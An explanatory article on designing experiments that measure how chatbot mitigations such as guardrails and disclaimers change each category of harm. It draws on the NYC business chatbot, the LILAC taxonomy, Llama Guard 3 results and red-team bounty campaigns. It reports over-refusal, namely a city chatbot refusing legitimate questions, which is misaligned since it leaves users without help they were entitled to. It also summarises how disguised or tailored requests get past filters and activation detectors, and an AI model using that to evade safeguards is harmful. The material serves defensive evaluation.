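# Experiments on how chatbot mitigations change each category of harm

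## Mitigations, risk categories and what it means to measure an effect

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, which composes each answer afresh, so operators cannot read every answer before users do, and some answers are false, abusive or dangerous. Developers and operators respond with mitigations, which are measures meant to make harm from a chatbot less likely, such as extra training, written instructions to the model, human review of answers, on-screen warnings, and guardrails (automated filters that check what the user writes or what the chatbot answers, and can block it). Experiments on mitigations try to measure how much each one changes the rate of each kind of harm.

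When a chatbot gives harmful advice and its operator adds both a filter and a disclaimer, nobody knows which of the two helps, or against which harm.

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about local rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and got answers that would have led businesses to break the law, for instance by taking a cut of employees' tips. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city then added disclaimers, improved some of the answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that the chatbot continued to give false answers after the disclaimers went up, including some about the disclaimers themselves.

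By 2025 the chatbot was also refusing legitimate questions. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) cites an analysis by the operating agency of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, of which it left 23 unanswered. It replied to questions about rubbish collection and business licences by saying that its knowledge covered only city government topics, although both are city government topics. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is called a false refusal, and a mitigation that prevents harm by limiting what a chatbot says can easily cause more of them. These refusals may have come from the chatbot's narrower range or from something in the underlying documents, which the agency kept updating and which from March 2025 included material from 311, the city's general information service. An outsider can observe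 only the combined effect of these changes. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026.

### A map of what might help

LILAC, the List of Interventions for LLM-Assisted Chatbots ("LLM" stands for large language model), is a sensible starting point for sorting mitigations from harms. Stanley and Lettie compiled it at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and describe it in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (2024). They searched the AI Incident Database, an open collection of news reports about failures of AI systems, for "chatbot" or "LLM" and found 135 incidents. They kept only those in which a user had conversed with the system and its output had led, or according to the reports could lead, to a bad outcome. They excluded cases that didn't involve generating new content, such as breaches of account security. This left 52 incidents, including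 the one involving New York's chatbot.

They derived ten risk categories from these incidents. Seven concern what the chatbot writes, and the last three in the table concern how it presents itself, as a person or a partner. The right-hand column shows how many of LILAC's 30 mitigations Stanley and Lettie link to each category.

| Risk category | Example | Linked mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a fare discount; the airline had to pay damages | 22 |
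| Performative utterances (deals or commitments the operator never intended) | A car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1 | 6 |
| Information enabling malicious actions | Users with little coding skill built malware | 6 |
| Bad advice or failure to help | An eating-disorder charity's chatbot gave weight-loss advice | 25 |
| Leakage | A model reproduced names and email addresses from its training data | 9 |
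| Toxic and disrespectful content | Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a user | 16 |
| Biased statements and recommendations | Recommendations that perpetuate disparities between groups | 19 |
| Attempts to fill an inappropriate role | "Father Justin", a chatbot, claimed to be a real priest | 14 |
| Emotional bonds | Users of Replika, a companion app, suffered when their companions' behaviour suddenly changed | 8 |
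| Serving as an object of fantasy, violence or abuse | Users abused Replika companions and posted the exchanges online | 7 |

News reports are good evidence that a harm can happen but give little indication of how often it does, because nobody knows how many uneventful conversations took place besides the 52 reported incidents. The evidence is also weaker for some categories than for others. No incident in the database involves biased statements, a category Stanley and Lettie added from published papers. They also note that in most incidents involving users' well-being, the press presumed an injury without firm evidence of one.

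The two researchers drew the 30 mitigations from a looser survey of academic papers, commercial tools and experts they already knew. They assigned 25 of the mitigations to six phases of an exchange with a chatbot. The other five, which they call holistic, apply to the website or the whole experience.

| Phase | Mitigations |
|---|---|
| Outside the phases (5) | Website disclaimer; access control such as age checks; transfer to a human agent; user feedback and reporting; limits on session time |
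| Input processing (4) | Confirming what the user meant; refusing problematic queries; removing personal data; removing offensive words |
| Intent matching (4) | Having the model adapt preapproved answers; returning preapproved answers to certain queries; constraining the model tightly on certain queries; using the model only beforehand, to help write preapproved content |
| Content generation (4) | Better instructions to the model; a test pipeline; cleaner source documents; red teaming, in which people hunt for failures |
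| Automated review and integration (4) | Output guardrails; merging answers from several models; picking the best of several answers; automatic rewriting |
| Human review (2) | An expert's check after the user has the answer; a human agent who works with the model's help |
| Presentation to the user (7) | A fitting persona; hedging language in the answers; suggested queries; prompts to think critically; controls to redirect the conversation; source passages; answers from several models side by side |

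An appendix maps mitigations to risk categories. Stanley and Lettie linked a mitigation to a risk if they found evidence of somebody applying it against that risk, or if they could explain to each other how it might reasonably help. Neither criterion requires anyone to have observed the harm becoming less common. The map links 132 of 300 possible pairs. It links output guardrails to all ten categories, although Stanley and Lettie say that detection works better for some than for others. It links the website disclaimer to eight, although they concede in a footnote that controlled studies do not support its supposed effect. Bad advice has 25 links and unintended deals have six, but these counts reflect how many ideas people have had about each problem and are weak evidence of which is easier to solve. The links in LILAC are best read as a useful set of hypotheses.

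Other catalogues have similar limits. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks by governments, standards bodies and research organisations. Four of the frameworks do not link their measures to particular risks, even implicitly, and Saeri and colleagues call mapping mitigations to risks a critical next step. They state that their taxonomy does not evaluate effectiveness, cost or interaction effects. They define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". This suits a catalogue but would be awkward in an experiment, because a measure found to have no effect would not count as a mitigation. The definition above is therefore based on a measure's purpose.

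Records of what organisations do after something goes wrong have a different gap because they cannot show what would have happened without the response. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 press articles about AI incidents and found explicit responses in 6,893 of them. They sorted the responses into a taxonomy that now includes lawsuits, financial controls and "Avoidance & Denial". The articles are good evidence of how people respond, but without a comparison to doing nothing, they cannot show which responses work.

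Stanley and Lettie see measurement as the next step. They ask researchers to take one mitigation, find the tools that are said to provide it, and measure how well each tool performs across all the risk categories and subcategories it is said to address. For example, they suggest that a filter sold as a guard against toxic content might detect discriminatory language much better than harassment.

MITRE has since released an open test harness, software that runs a set of tests on a chatbot and scores the answers. Its page lists 24 types of harmful content, drawn from incident reports, and presents the scores as a way to compare systems. The published code, MITRE's *List of Interventions for LLM-Assisted Chatbots*, has 23 metrics. Each is a prompt that has a language model, the grader, decide whether an answer is harmful. A demonstration program can also insert a chosen problem into an answer,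 check whether the grader detects it, and have the chatbot rewrite the answer.

One run of the harness yields a score for one chatbot. To measure the effect of a mitigation, an experimenter has to run the harness at least once with the mitigation off and once with it on. The harness's metrics can also serve as a mitigation, by flagging answers for rewriting. If the experimenter then uses the same metrics to score the result, any harm they cannot detect will remain in the answers without affecting the score, and the mitigation will look better than it is.

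### The table that experiments would fill

Experiments on mitigations are meant to replace each link in the LILAC map with a measured number. The result is a table with mitigations as rows, risk categories as columns, and in each cell the change in harm rate that the mitigation causes. These terms all need precise definitions.

A harm rate is the share of answers, conversations or users in which a defined harm occurs. The denominator matters as much as the count, as the argument over New York's chatbot shows. In July and August 2025 users asked it more than 2,200 questions, and 70 people clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, 50 of them thumbs-down. The city agency put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses. The New York City Comptroller put it at 71% of those who gave any feedback, and objected that the agency's figure treats every silent user as a satisfied one. The two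 sides also disagreed about accuracy. The agency claimed over 95%, counting only the prompts it had recorded; on the number of questions asked, the auditors calculated, the weekly rates for August ran from 84.8% to 92.7%. (The feedback figures are not harm rates in any case, since a thumbs-down may mean only that the answer was slow or dull.)

An experiment compares two or more arms, which are simply its conditions, such as "filter off" and "filter on". The baseline is the arm against which the experimenter judges the others, usually the same chatbot without the mitigation under test. Write p₀ for the harm rate in the baseline arm and p₁ for the rate with the mitigation on. Two summaries of the effect are in common use:

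- risk difference = p₁ − p₀
- relative risk = p₁ / p₀

If 2% of answers to a set of health questions contain harmful advice with the filter off and 1% do with it on, the risk difference is minus one percentage point, or one fewer harmful answer per hundred. The relative risk is 0.5, meaning the filter halved the rate of harmful answers. A fall from 0.02% to 0.01% gives the same relative risk but prevents only one harmful answer in ten thousand, while a fall from 20% to 19% gives the same risk difference but leaves 95% of the harm in place. Since the ten risk categories surely differ greatly in frequency, a table cell with only one of these summaries will mislead some readers, and the safest entry is the pair of rates. If the harm never occurs in the baseline arm, the relative risk is undefined and the test cannot show a benefit.

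The measured effect also depends on whether the denominator is answers or users. Suppose each user receives 20 answers, each with an independent chance of harm, and a filter halves that chance from 2% to 1%. The share of users who meet at least one harmful answer falls from about 33% to about 18%. That is a relative reduction of a little less than half, but the risk difference is about 15 percentage points per user, compared with one per answer.

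Measuring changes in small rates also takes large experiments. A difference between two harmful answers in a hundred and one in a hundred could easily be luck. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 2% to 1%, at the conventional 5% significance level, requires roughly 2,300 independent answers in each arm. Experimenters also need to ask each question more than once, because the same question can get different answers. The auditors in New York got a refusal when they first asked about business rubbish and a detailed reply when they asked again.

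The table needs a separate column for false refusals, which LILAC does not provide, with harmless requests as the denominator. Stanley and Lettie warn that output guardrails might block useful answers, yet their fourth category combines harmful advice with unhelpful responses. A filter that replaced every piece of dangerous advice with a needless refusal could therefore leave that category's total unchanged, while an experimenter who counted only harmful advice would conclude that the filter had worked. The false refusal rate was 48% on the 48 questions from New York, but this does not estimate the rate for all users, because the agency's report had singled those questions out.

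### A bare chatbot or a protected one

A filter's measured effect also depends on the baseline. The experimenter can add the filter to a bare chatbot or to one that already has instructions, a review step and a disclaimer, and the two effects can differ widely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter alone cuts bad advice from 2% to 1%, better instructions alone cut it to 0.8%, and the two together cut it to 0.7%. The filter then reduces bad advice by one percentage point on the bare chatbot but by only a tenth of a point on top of the instructions, because the instructions already prevent most of the answers it would have caught.

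Stanley and Lettie use the Swiss cheese model from safety research to describe how mitigations combine. Each mitigation is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. A mitigation that misses the same harms as another therefore adds little, even if it looks effective alone. Experiments on the stack, the set of mitigations working on the same chatbot at once, can test how well the separate effects predict the joint one.

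Someone comparing two filters for general use probably wants to know each filter's effect on a bare chatbot, because that doesn't depend on one operator's other choices. An operator deciding whether to keep paying for a filter wants to know what it adds to everything else already in place. LILAC's baseline is a chatbot that searches a set of source documents and answers from what it finds, with none of the 30 mitigations added. Even this chatbot is not quite bare if the operator rents the underlying model from a developer who has already trained it to refuse certain requests. Readers therefore need to know what else was running to interpret a number in the table.

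Researchers disagree about which experiments can measure a mitigation's effect on harm. Some would switch a single mitigation on and off over a fixed set of prompts and hold everything else constant, so that only the mitigation can explain any difference. Others would test the whole system as users meet it, because the harm that reaches them depends on how all its parts work together. A third group calls for randomised experiments with people, because harms such as acting on bad advice or growing dependent on a chatbot happen to users, and researchers cannot tell from the text of an answer whether they occurred.

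## The case for switching one mitigation on and off over fixed prompts

To isolate the effect of one mitigation, experimenters usually run a bench test, away from live users. They run a fixed set of prompts through the chatbot with the mitigation off, then again with it on, and compare the answers. If nothing else differs between the two runs, and harmful answers become rarer by more than chance would explain, the mitigation caused the drop. Outsiders could not draw that conclusion about New York's chatbot because several things changed at once.

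A bench test can also test for harms that are too rare to study in ordinary use. An operator might wait months for enough users to mention self-harm, but an experimenter can write a thousand prompts about it and as many as needed for every other risk category. The test also doesn't put users at risk, because only the graders read the answers. A trial with real users would withhold a protection from people in the "filter off" arm who may need it.

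### Setting up the two arms

The experimenter first lists everything besides the mitigation that could affect an answer and holds it constant: the exact version of the model, the operator's instructions, the source documents, any earlier turns of the conversation and the settings for generating text. Companies sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name, so alternating between runs with the mitigation on and off is safer than doing all of one in March and all of the other in April.

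The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero to make the answers repeatable, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. In one of his constructed examples, the same model's average score on the same questions rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature is set to zero.

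An even tighter design is possible for filters. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a filter on a small open model. They generated and stored one answer to each of 970 prompts, then used the filter's scores to work out which answers each configuration would have delivered. Both arms therefore start from the same text and differ only in the filter's decisions. New instructions and further training change the answers themselves, so experimenters testing those mitigations have to generate new answers for each arm.

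Each risk category needs prompts that could lead to the harm and harmless prompts that resemble them. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, offer a good model for building such pairs, although they studied instructions to a simulated hospital robot, not a chatbot. They had a language model write 30 harmful instructions in each of nine categories, then rewrite each as a harmless instruction of similar structure and length. They ruled out simple negation, such as turning "ignore the alarm" into "do not ignore the alarm". With pairs like these, a mitigation that makes the system refuse everything will do well on the harmful prompts but very badly on the harmless ones.

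In some categories, the risky prompts look innocent. The Air Canada customer who received false information had asked an ordinary question about fares. To test for false information, the experimenter needs ordinary questions with known answers, preferably ones the chatbot tends to get wrong.

The experimenter also has to define harm before seeing the results, and the graders should not know which arm an answer came from. In the user study for *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), graders saw the question and the answer but not the name of the model. A filter's stock refusal message identifies the arm, so the experimenter can replace every refusal, from either arm, with the same neutral sentence before grading. This keeps knowledge of the arm from biasing the graders, though they will still make mistakes.

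### Comparing prompt by prompt

Since both arms contain the same prompts, each prompt has one of four outcomes. Suppose an experimenter runs 1,000 prompts from one category and gets these (invented) results:

| | Harmful with mitigation on | Safe with mitigation on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful with mitigation off | 9 | 11 |
| Safe with mitigation off | 1 | 979 |

The harm rate falls from 2% (20 prompts) to 1% (10 prompts). The McNemar test is the usual way to check whether such a fall could be luck. It uses only the prompts whose outcome changed, which here are the eleven that became safe and the one that became harmful. If the mitigation made no difference to the harm rate, each changed prompt would be equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as eleven to one about 0.6% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation. The size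 of the effect is calculated over all 1,000 prompts, including the 988 that didn't change, and is (11 − 1)/1,000, or one percentage point.

The same two rates would have been much less convincing if the experimenter had used a different set of 1,000 prompts in each arm. A difference that large would arise by chance nearly 7% of the time, because one set might have contained more difficult prompts. Comparing the results for each prompt with the mitigation on and off removes that source of noise.

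The same logic applies when graders give scores instead of labeling each response harmful or safe. The experimenter subtracts one arm's score from the other's on every prompt and uses those differences to calculate the standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" and shows that it grows with the correlation between the two sets of scores. By his formula, if both sets have the same variance, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the estimated difference. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), which evaluates a form of safety training, applies paired tests to helpfulness and harm scores, separately for different types of prompt.

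The stored answers of Cognetti and Krishnamachari show how much a paired comparison can reveal. One of their configurations sends doubtful cases to a review step performed by software, which checks the model's answer before the user gets it. With that check off, 47 of 720 harmful prompts received an answer, and with it on, 40 did. Separate confidence intervals around 6.5% and 5.6% would overlap almost entirely, and a reader might conclude that the check did nothing. But the answers were the same in both arms, so the check certainly stopped seven of them. The only open question is how often it would do so on other prompts of this kind, and seven out of 720 suggests somewhere between 0.4% and 2%. The check also blocked answers to six of the 250 harmless prompts, which is a high price for seven harmful ones. (The intervals that Cognetti and Krishnamachari publish for their main results ignore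 the pairing, as they acknowledge.)

### How many prompts each category needs

The earlier figure of roughly 2,300 independent answers per arm, for a fall from 2% to 1%, comes from the standard formula for separate prompts, where p₀ and p₁ are again the harm rates with the mitigation off and on:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and an 80% chance of detection. When the same prompts go through both arms, the answer depends instead on how many prompts change. Let h be the share that change from harmful to safe and s the share that change from safe to harmful:

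n = [1.96 × √(h + s) + 0.84 × √(h + s − (h − s)²)]² / (h − s)²

If 1.1% of prompts become safe and 0.1% become harmful, the experiment needs about 940 prompts. Only about eleven of them will change, and the result depends on those eleven.

The large saving depends on the same prompts producing harmful answers in both arms. If instead every prompt has a 2% chance of a harmful answer with the mitigation off and an independent 1% chance with it on, about 2% of prompts change from harmful to safe and 1% change the other way. The formula then again gives about 2,300. A small pilot that runs each prompt several times will show which situation is closer to the truth.

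Ten categories make the bill considerably larger:

| Design, for a fall from 2% to 1% | Prompts per category | Prompts for ten categories | Answers to grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts in each arm | 2,300 per arm | 46,000 | 46,000 |
| Same prompts in both arms | 940 | 9,400 | 18,800 |
| Same prompts, five runs in each arm | 940 | 9,400 | 94,000 |
| Same prompts, stricter threshold for ten comparisons | 1,600 | 16,000 | 32,000 |

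These figures exclude the harmless prompts. Including enough of them to measure false refusals with similar precision would double the total. Grading the 18,800 answers alone would take a person more than 300 hours at a minute each. Testing all 30 of LILAC's mitigations would take about 291,000 answers, even if every comparison reuses the same "off" answers from the bare chatbot.

The last row of the table covers the problem with testing many categories at once. If a mitigation has no effect on any of ten categories, and the experimenter tests each at 5% significance, there's about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect. Holm's procedure, a common correction, requires the smallest of the ten p-values to be below 0.5% before any result counts as significant. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the mitigation did nothing.)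 *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, recommends correcting for every comparison, including those the user might prefer not to report.

Changes in rare harms take the most prompts to detect. Detecting a fall from 0.02% to 0.01% in one category takes about 94,000 prompts, with changes in the same proportions as before, while a fall from 20% to 10% takes only about 90. Experimenters therefore have reason to choose prompts that are likely to produce harmful responses, and sometimes a chatbot that readily gives them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, chose a weakly protected model as their main target because they could not study how defences fail together if the defences almost never failed.

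Published tests are often far smaller than these calculations require. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), a strict filter cut the rate of harmful answers to malware requests from about 48% to 38% on 50 prompts, a net change of about five prompts. Even if five answers became safe and none became harmful, the p-value from a McNemar test would be about 0.06, just above the usual threshold. With 30 prompts in a category, as in Nakao and Takemoto's set, a significant result requires at least six answers to change, all in the same direction. A mitigation with an effect of less than 20 percentage points would therefore be very hard to detect in any one category.

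A small test that finds no significant change doesn't show that the mitigation is harmless or useless in that category. To show that, the experimenter has to decide in advance how large a change would matter, then rule out anything larger. *SafeStart* (2026), which studies how much a technique for running models more cheaply reduces their safety, sets this margin at three percentage points. But the margin has to suit the harm. If a category starts at a harm rate of 2%, a three-point margin would allow the rate to more than double.

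### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Since answers to the same prompt vary, one run per arm gives a noisy picture. Miller divides the variance of an average score into two parts. One comes from the choice of prompts, and the other from the randomness of the answers to each prompt. With n prompts and K runs of each,

variance = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

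Running each prompt more times shrinks only the second term of the variance. In an example where the prompts are evenly spread from very easy to very hard, two runs per prompt cut the variance by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

The value of running each prompt more than once depends on how a rare harm is spread across prompts. If 2% of prompts always produce a harmful answer and the others never do, one run of each prompt identifies all those that do, and further runs waste money. If every prompt produces a harmful answer 2% of the time, five runs of 200 prompts are as good as one run of 1,000. Rare harms could fall anywhere between these two extremes.

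The McNemar test requires a single verdict per prompt, so an experimenter with five runs has to combine them. A rule such as "harmful if any of the five answers is harmful" changes the estimand, the quantity being estimated. A prompt with a 2% chance of harm per answer has almost a 10% chance of at least one harmful answer in five. It is usually clearer to record each prompt's share of harmful answers in each arm and analyse the differences as scores.

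Running the same arm twice is also worthwhile, because any verdicts that differ between the two runs are noise. A mitigation that changes no more verdicts than a rerun does has not been shown to have an effect. *SafeStart* includes such reruns, with the prompts in a different order each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar null test that compares two samples from one model.

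An experimenter could produce 940 prompts with less work by taking 94 basic requests and having a language model phrase each in ten ways. But a filter that catches one version of a request will probably catch most of the others, so the ten results partly repeat each other. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 940 prompts provide only as much information as about 170 independent ones.

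Treating related responses as independent can make a result look far more certain than it is. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. The *Calibrated Instrument* paper cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. To estimate uncertainty, the paper resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. Repeated runs of one prompt also need to be resampled together, because they aren't independent either.

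### Results by risk category

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's July 2024 paper introducing its Llama 3 language models, includes one of the early results in this form. The paper reports a test of Llama Guard 3, a smaller model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Meta ran the largest Llama 3 model on English prompts without Llama Guard 3, with it checking users' prompts, with it checking the model's answers, and with both checks on. The table shows the relative change, as a percentage, in violations, meaning answers that break Meta's safety policy. The last column is calculated from these percentages and gives the smallest number of violations without Llama Guard 3 that could have produced them.

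| Hazard category | Checking prompts | Checking answers | Both | Smallest baseline count that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | −53% | −47% | −59% | 17 |
| Defamation | −86% | −100% | −100% | 7 |
| Elections | −100% | −100% | −100% | cannot tell |
| Hate | −36% | −82% | −91% | 11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0% | 0% | 0% | cannot tell |
| Intellectual property | −88% | −100% | −100% | 8 |
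| Non-violent crimes | −80% | −80% | −100% | 5 |
| Privacy | −40% | −60% | −60% | 5 |
| Sex-related crimes | −75% | −75% | −88% | 8 |
| Sexual content | −100% | −100% | −100% | cannot tell |
| Specialised advice | −70% | −70% | −70% | 10 |
| Suicide and self-harm | −62% | −31% | −62% | 13 |
| Violent crimes | −67% | −53% | −80% | 15 |

Results for each category of harm are much more informative than an overall figure. The better position for the check seems to depend on the harm. Checking answers worked better than checking prompts against hate, but worse against suicide and self-harm. An operator who saw only the overall reduction for English, 86% with both checks on, wouldn't know that privacy violations fell by 60%.

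The true counts may be several times those in the last column, but if they are close to that small, many of the differences between categories could be due to chance. If a mitigation prevents three violations out of five, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. As the weapons row shows, relative changes need counts beside them, because a change of 0% can mean either that the filter missed every violation or that the model committed none.

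Meta also measured false refusals, but the table gives them only for all categories combined. Checking prompts raised them by 95%, checking answers by 25% and checking both by 102%. Meta suggests that developers use the table to decide which categories to switch on, but the table doesn't show how many of the extra refusals each category causes.

More recent work only partly replaces Meta's table. Cognetti and Krishnamachari provide the counts that Meta's table lacks. Their filter cut the number of harmful prompts answered from 527 of 720 (73.2%) to 17 (2.4%), but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 3 of 250 (1.2%) to 27 (10.8%). However, they break down the results by the collection each prompt came from, not by type of harm. They also count every answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, although six of the 40 they checked by hand were safe.

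*The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) compares three sets of instructions for a well-being chatbot and reports results by subject, from loneliness to eating disorders. The most strongly validating set lowered safety scores. In the models most sensitive to the instructions, the drop was particularly large for loneliness and social isolation and for substance use. Instructions to be supportive are hardly a safety filter, but a test of a filter should likewise change one thing, keep the models the same, and report each subject separately.

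*Poly-Guard* (2025) compares how well guardrails detect different types of harmful content. On examples based on Instagram's policies, the average F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.715 for hate speech and only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Operators also need to know what a guardrail adds to the model's own refusals, because even an excellent detector prevents nothing if the model already refuses every request the guardrail would catch.

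Researchers working on other kinds of AI system have defined a similar table. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) built software that lets a language model propose actions in a business application, such as creating a client record. They can separately switch off each of its three safety layers: one hides actions the user has no permission to take, one checks the details of an action before carrying it out, and one asks the user to confirm sensitive steps. They define a "marginal contribution matrix" with a row for each layer and a column for each safety measure. Each cell would contain the difference in that measure between the full system and the system with that layer off.

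They left the runs needed to fill the matrix for future work. So far they have run 25 scenarios with all three layers on and again with all three off. Two unsafe actions occurred, both with the layers off. A difference of two is weak statistical evidence, and it doesn't show how much each layer contributed. Their plans for the future runs also conflict. The experimental protocol would remove each layer in turn and test all five families of safety-critical scenario, whereas the description of the matrix would test only the families relevant to the missing layer. The narrower plan needs fewer runs but would leave most of the matrix empty, including the cells that would show whether a layer affects harms it wasn't designed for.

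Sohail and Haider also point out that switching off the permission layer gives the model a longer list of actions to choose from, and the length alone might worsen its choices. Experiments on chatbot mitigations can have the same confound. Removing a paragraph of safety instructions also shortens the prompt, so a careful experimenter might replace it with neutral text of the same length.

### Prompts that no user wrote

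The main objection to bench tests is that fixed prompts represent neither real users nor determined attackers. Users ramble, return to a subject after an hour, and rephrase questions the chatbot refuses, and a list of single prompts captures none of this. Even the overall effect depends on which prompts the compilers happened to include. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filter cut the share of prompts answered by 66.7 percentage points in one collection of 520 harmful prompts and by 81.5 points in another of 200. The pooled figure of 70.8 points is closer to the first because that collection is larger, but the collections' relative sizes don't reflect how people use chatbots.

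Separate results for each category partly solve this. An operator that knows what its users ask about can weight the categories accordingly and ignore the pooled figure. But the prompts within each category still have to resemble real ones, and weighting can't help with harms that develop over weeks of conversation.

Attackers are a harder problem because they adapt. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that researchers have repeatedly broken defences that held against a fixed set of attacks by optimising new attacks against them. In their own experiments, a guardrail cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%, but a different kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Testing only the first attack would have given a precise but misleading estimate of the guardrail's effect.

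Defenders of bench tests can accept all of this and still argue that the tests show a mitigation's effect. If harmful answers fall when only the mitigation changes, the mitigation caused the fall on those prompts, whether or not the prompts are typical. That is enough to compare two filters on equal terms or to check that an update hasn't broken something. The tests also give a minimum for what a determined attacker can achieve, because the attacker could submit the most successful prompt on the list.

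The causal claim depends on keeping the test prompts away from whoever adjusts the mitigation. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned their more elaborate filter on the same 970 prompts they used to evaluate it, and found a modest advantage over a simpler filter. The advantage did not appear consistently on prompts they had held back.

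## The case for testing the whole system as it is deployed

If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the operator's protections have all failed to stop it. Many security evaluators and developers therefore want to measure the residual rate, which is the rate of harm that remains with the whole system running. This means testing with the kinds of requests the chatbot actually gets, including those from people trying to defeat its protections. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should prioritize clear product safety specifications and realistic attackers over abstract social biases or ethical principles.

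A complete system can also fail in ways that its parts wouldn't fail alone. Anthropic protects its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained to recognise exchanges that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that bugs in the surrounding software can let attacks through however good the classifiers are. Testing a classifier on stored text will not find these bugs.

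### Why a filter has no single strength

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested several safeguards on the same 100 harmful requests in three forms: plain, with one standard disguise for all requests, and with a disguise that software tailored to each request. The table shows the share of requests that each of four safeguards blocked on their main test model, an older open model called Vicuna.

| Safeguard | Plain | Standard disguise | Tailored disguise |
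|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable wording | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model (a language model trained to classify requests and answers) | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Detector reading the chatbot's internal activity, middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| The same kind of detector, early layer | 21% | 0% | 0% |

The wording filter used the same threshold throughout, so it is either perfect or useless, depending on the request. Any figure in between reflects the mixture of prompts in the test. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the shares of harmful requests in the three forms, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are a safeguard's block rates for them, then

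overall block rate = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃

For the wording filter, this is w₂, the share of requests with the standard disguise. The filter scores 50% on a test set where half the prompts have that disguise, and does nothing for an operator whose attackers never use it. Attackers also choose the mixture, and will drop a disguise that stops working. Even the guard model scored a steady 96% to 98% only on these three forms, and it did much worse against the second automated attack described earlier.

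The chatbot's underlying model matters too. When Alotaibi and Ahmed moved the middle-layer detector from Vicuna to Llama 2, it blocked 49% of the tailored requests instead of none. The wording filter's rates did not change, because its decision depends only on the prompt.

A safeguard that blocks most requests may also prevent little harm. Vicuna gave harmful answers to only 7% of the plain requests without any safeguard, and to 3% with the middle-layer detector on. The detector blocked 89% of the plain requests but prevented only about four harmful answers per hundred requests.

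### Skilled testers with a stated budget

Evaluators can measure a system's resistance to attack only against particular people with a certain amount of time, money and access. In its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, advises developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. Developers should then list the safeguards and gather evidence on the whole set or on single components, with third parties collecting or checking some of it. They should also plan regular retests, since new attacks appear after launch.

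*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such a test for an imaginary developer. Experts write harmful requests that represent what the attackers would need. Testers try to get the protected chatbot to fulfil them, and the developer plots how many requests each tester has succeeded with against the hours spent. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, so the testers must have at least comparable resources, more skill on average and a good reason to try hard.

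The developer then compares the hours with how long real attackers are likely to persist. Forty extra hours of work would deter someone willing to spend ten hours, but not someone willing to spend a year.

Anthropic's tests are among the largest of this kind. Testers received eight forbidden questions about weapons and could earn up to $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, for a technique that got them answered. Cunningham and colleagues count a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five of the eight answered, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. They compare four versions of the guardrails:

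| Guardrails | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and answers (oldest) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One check that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap screen, then a stronger check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
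| Screen reading the model's internal activity, then a stronger check (newest) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

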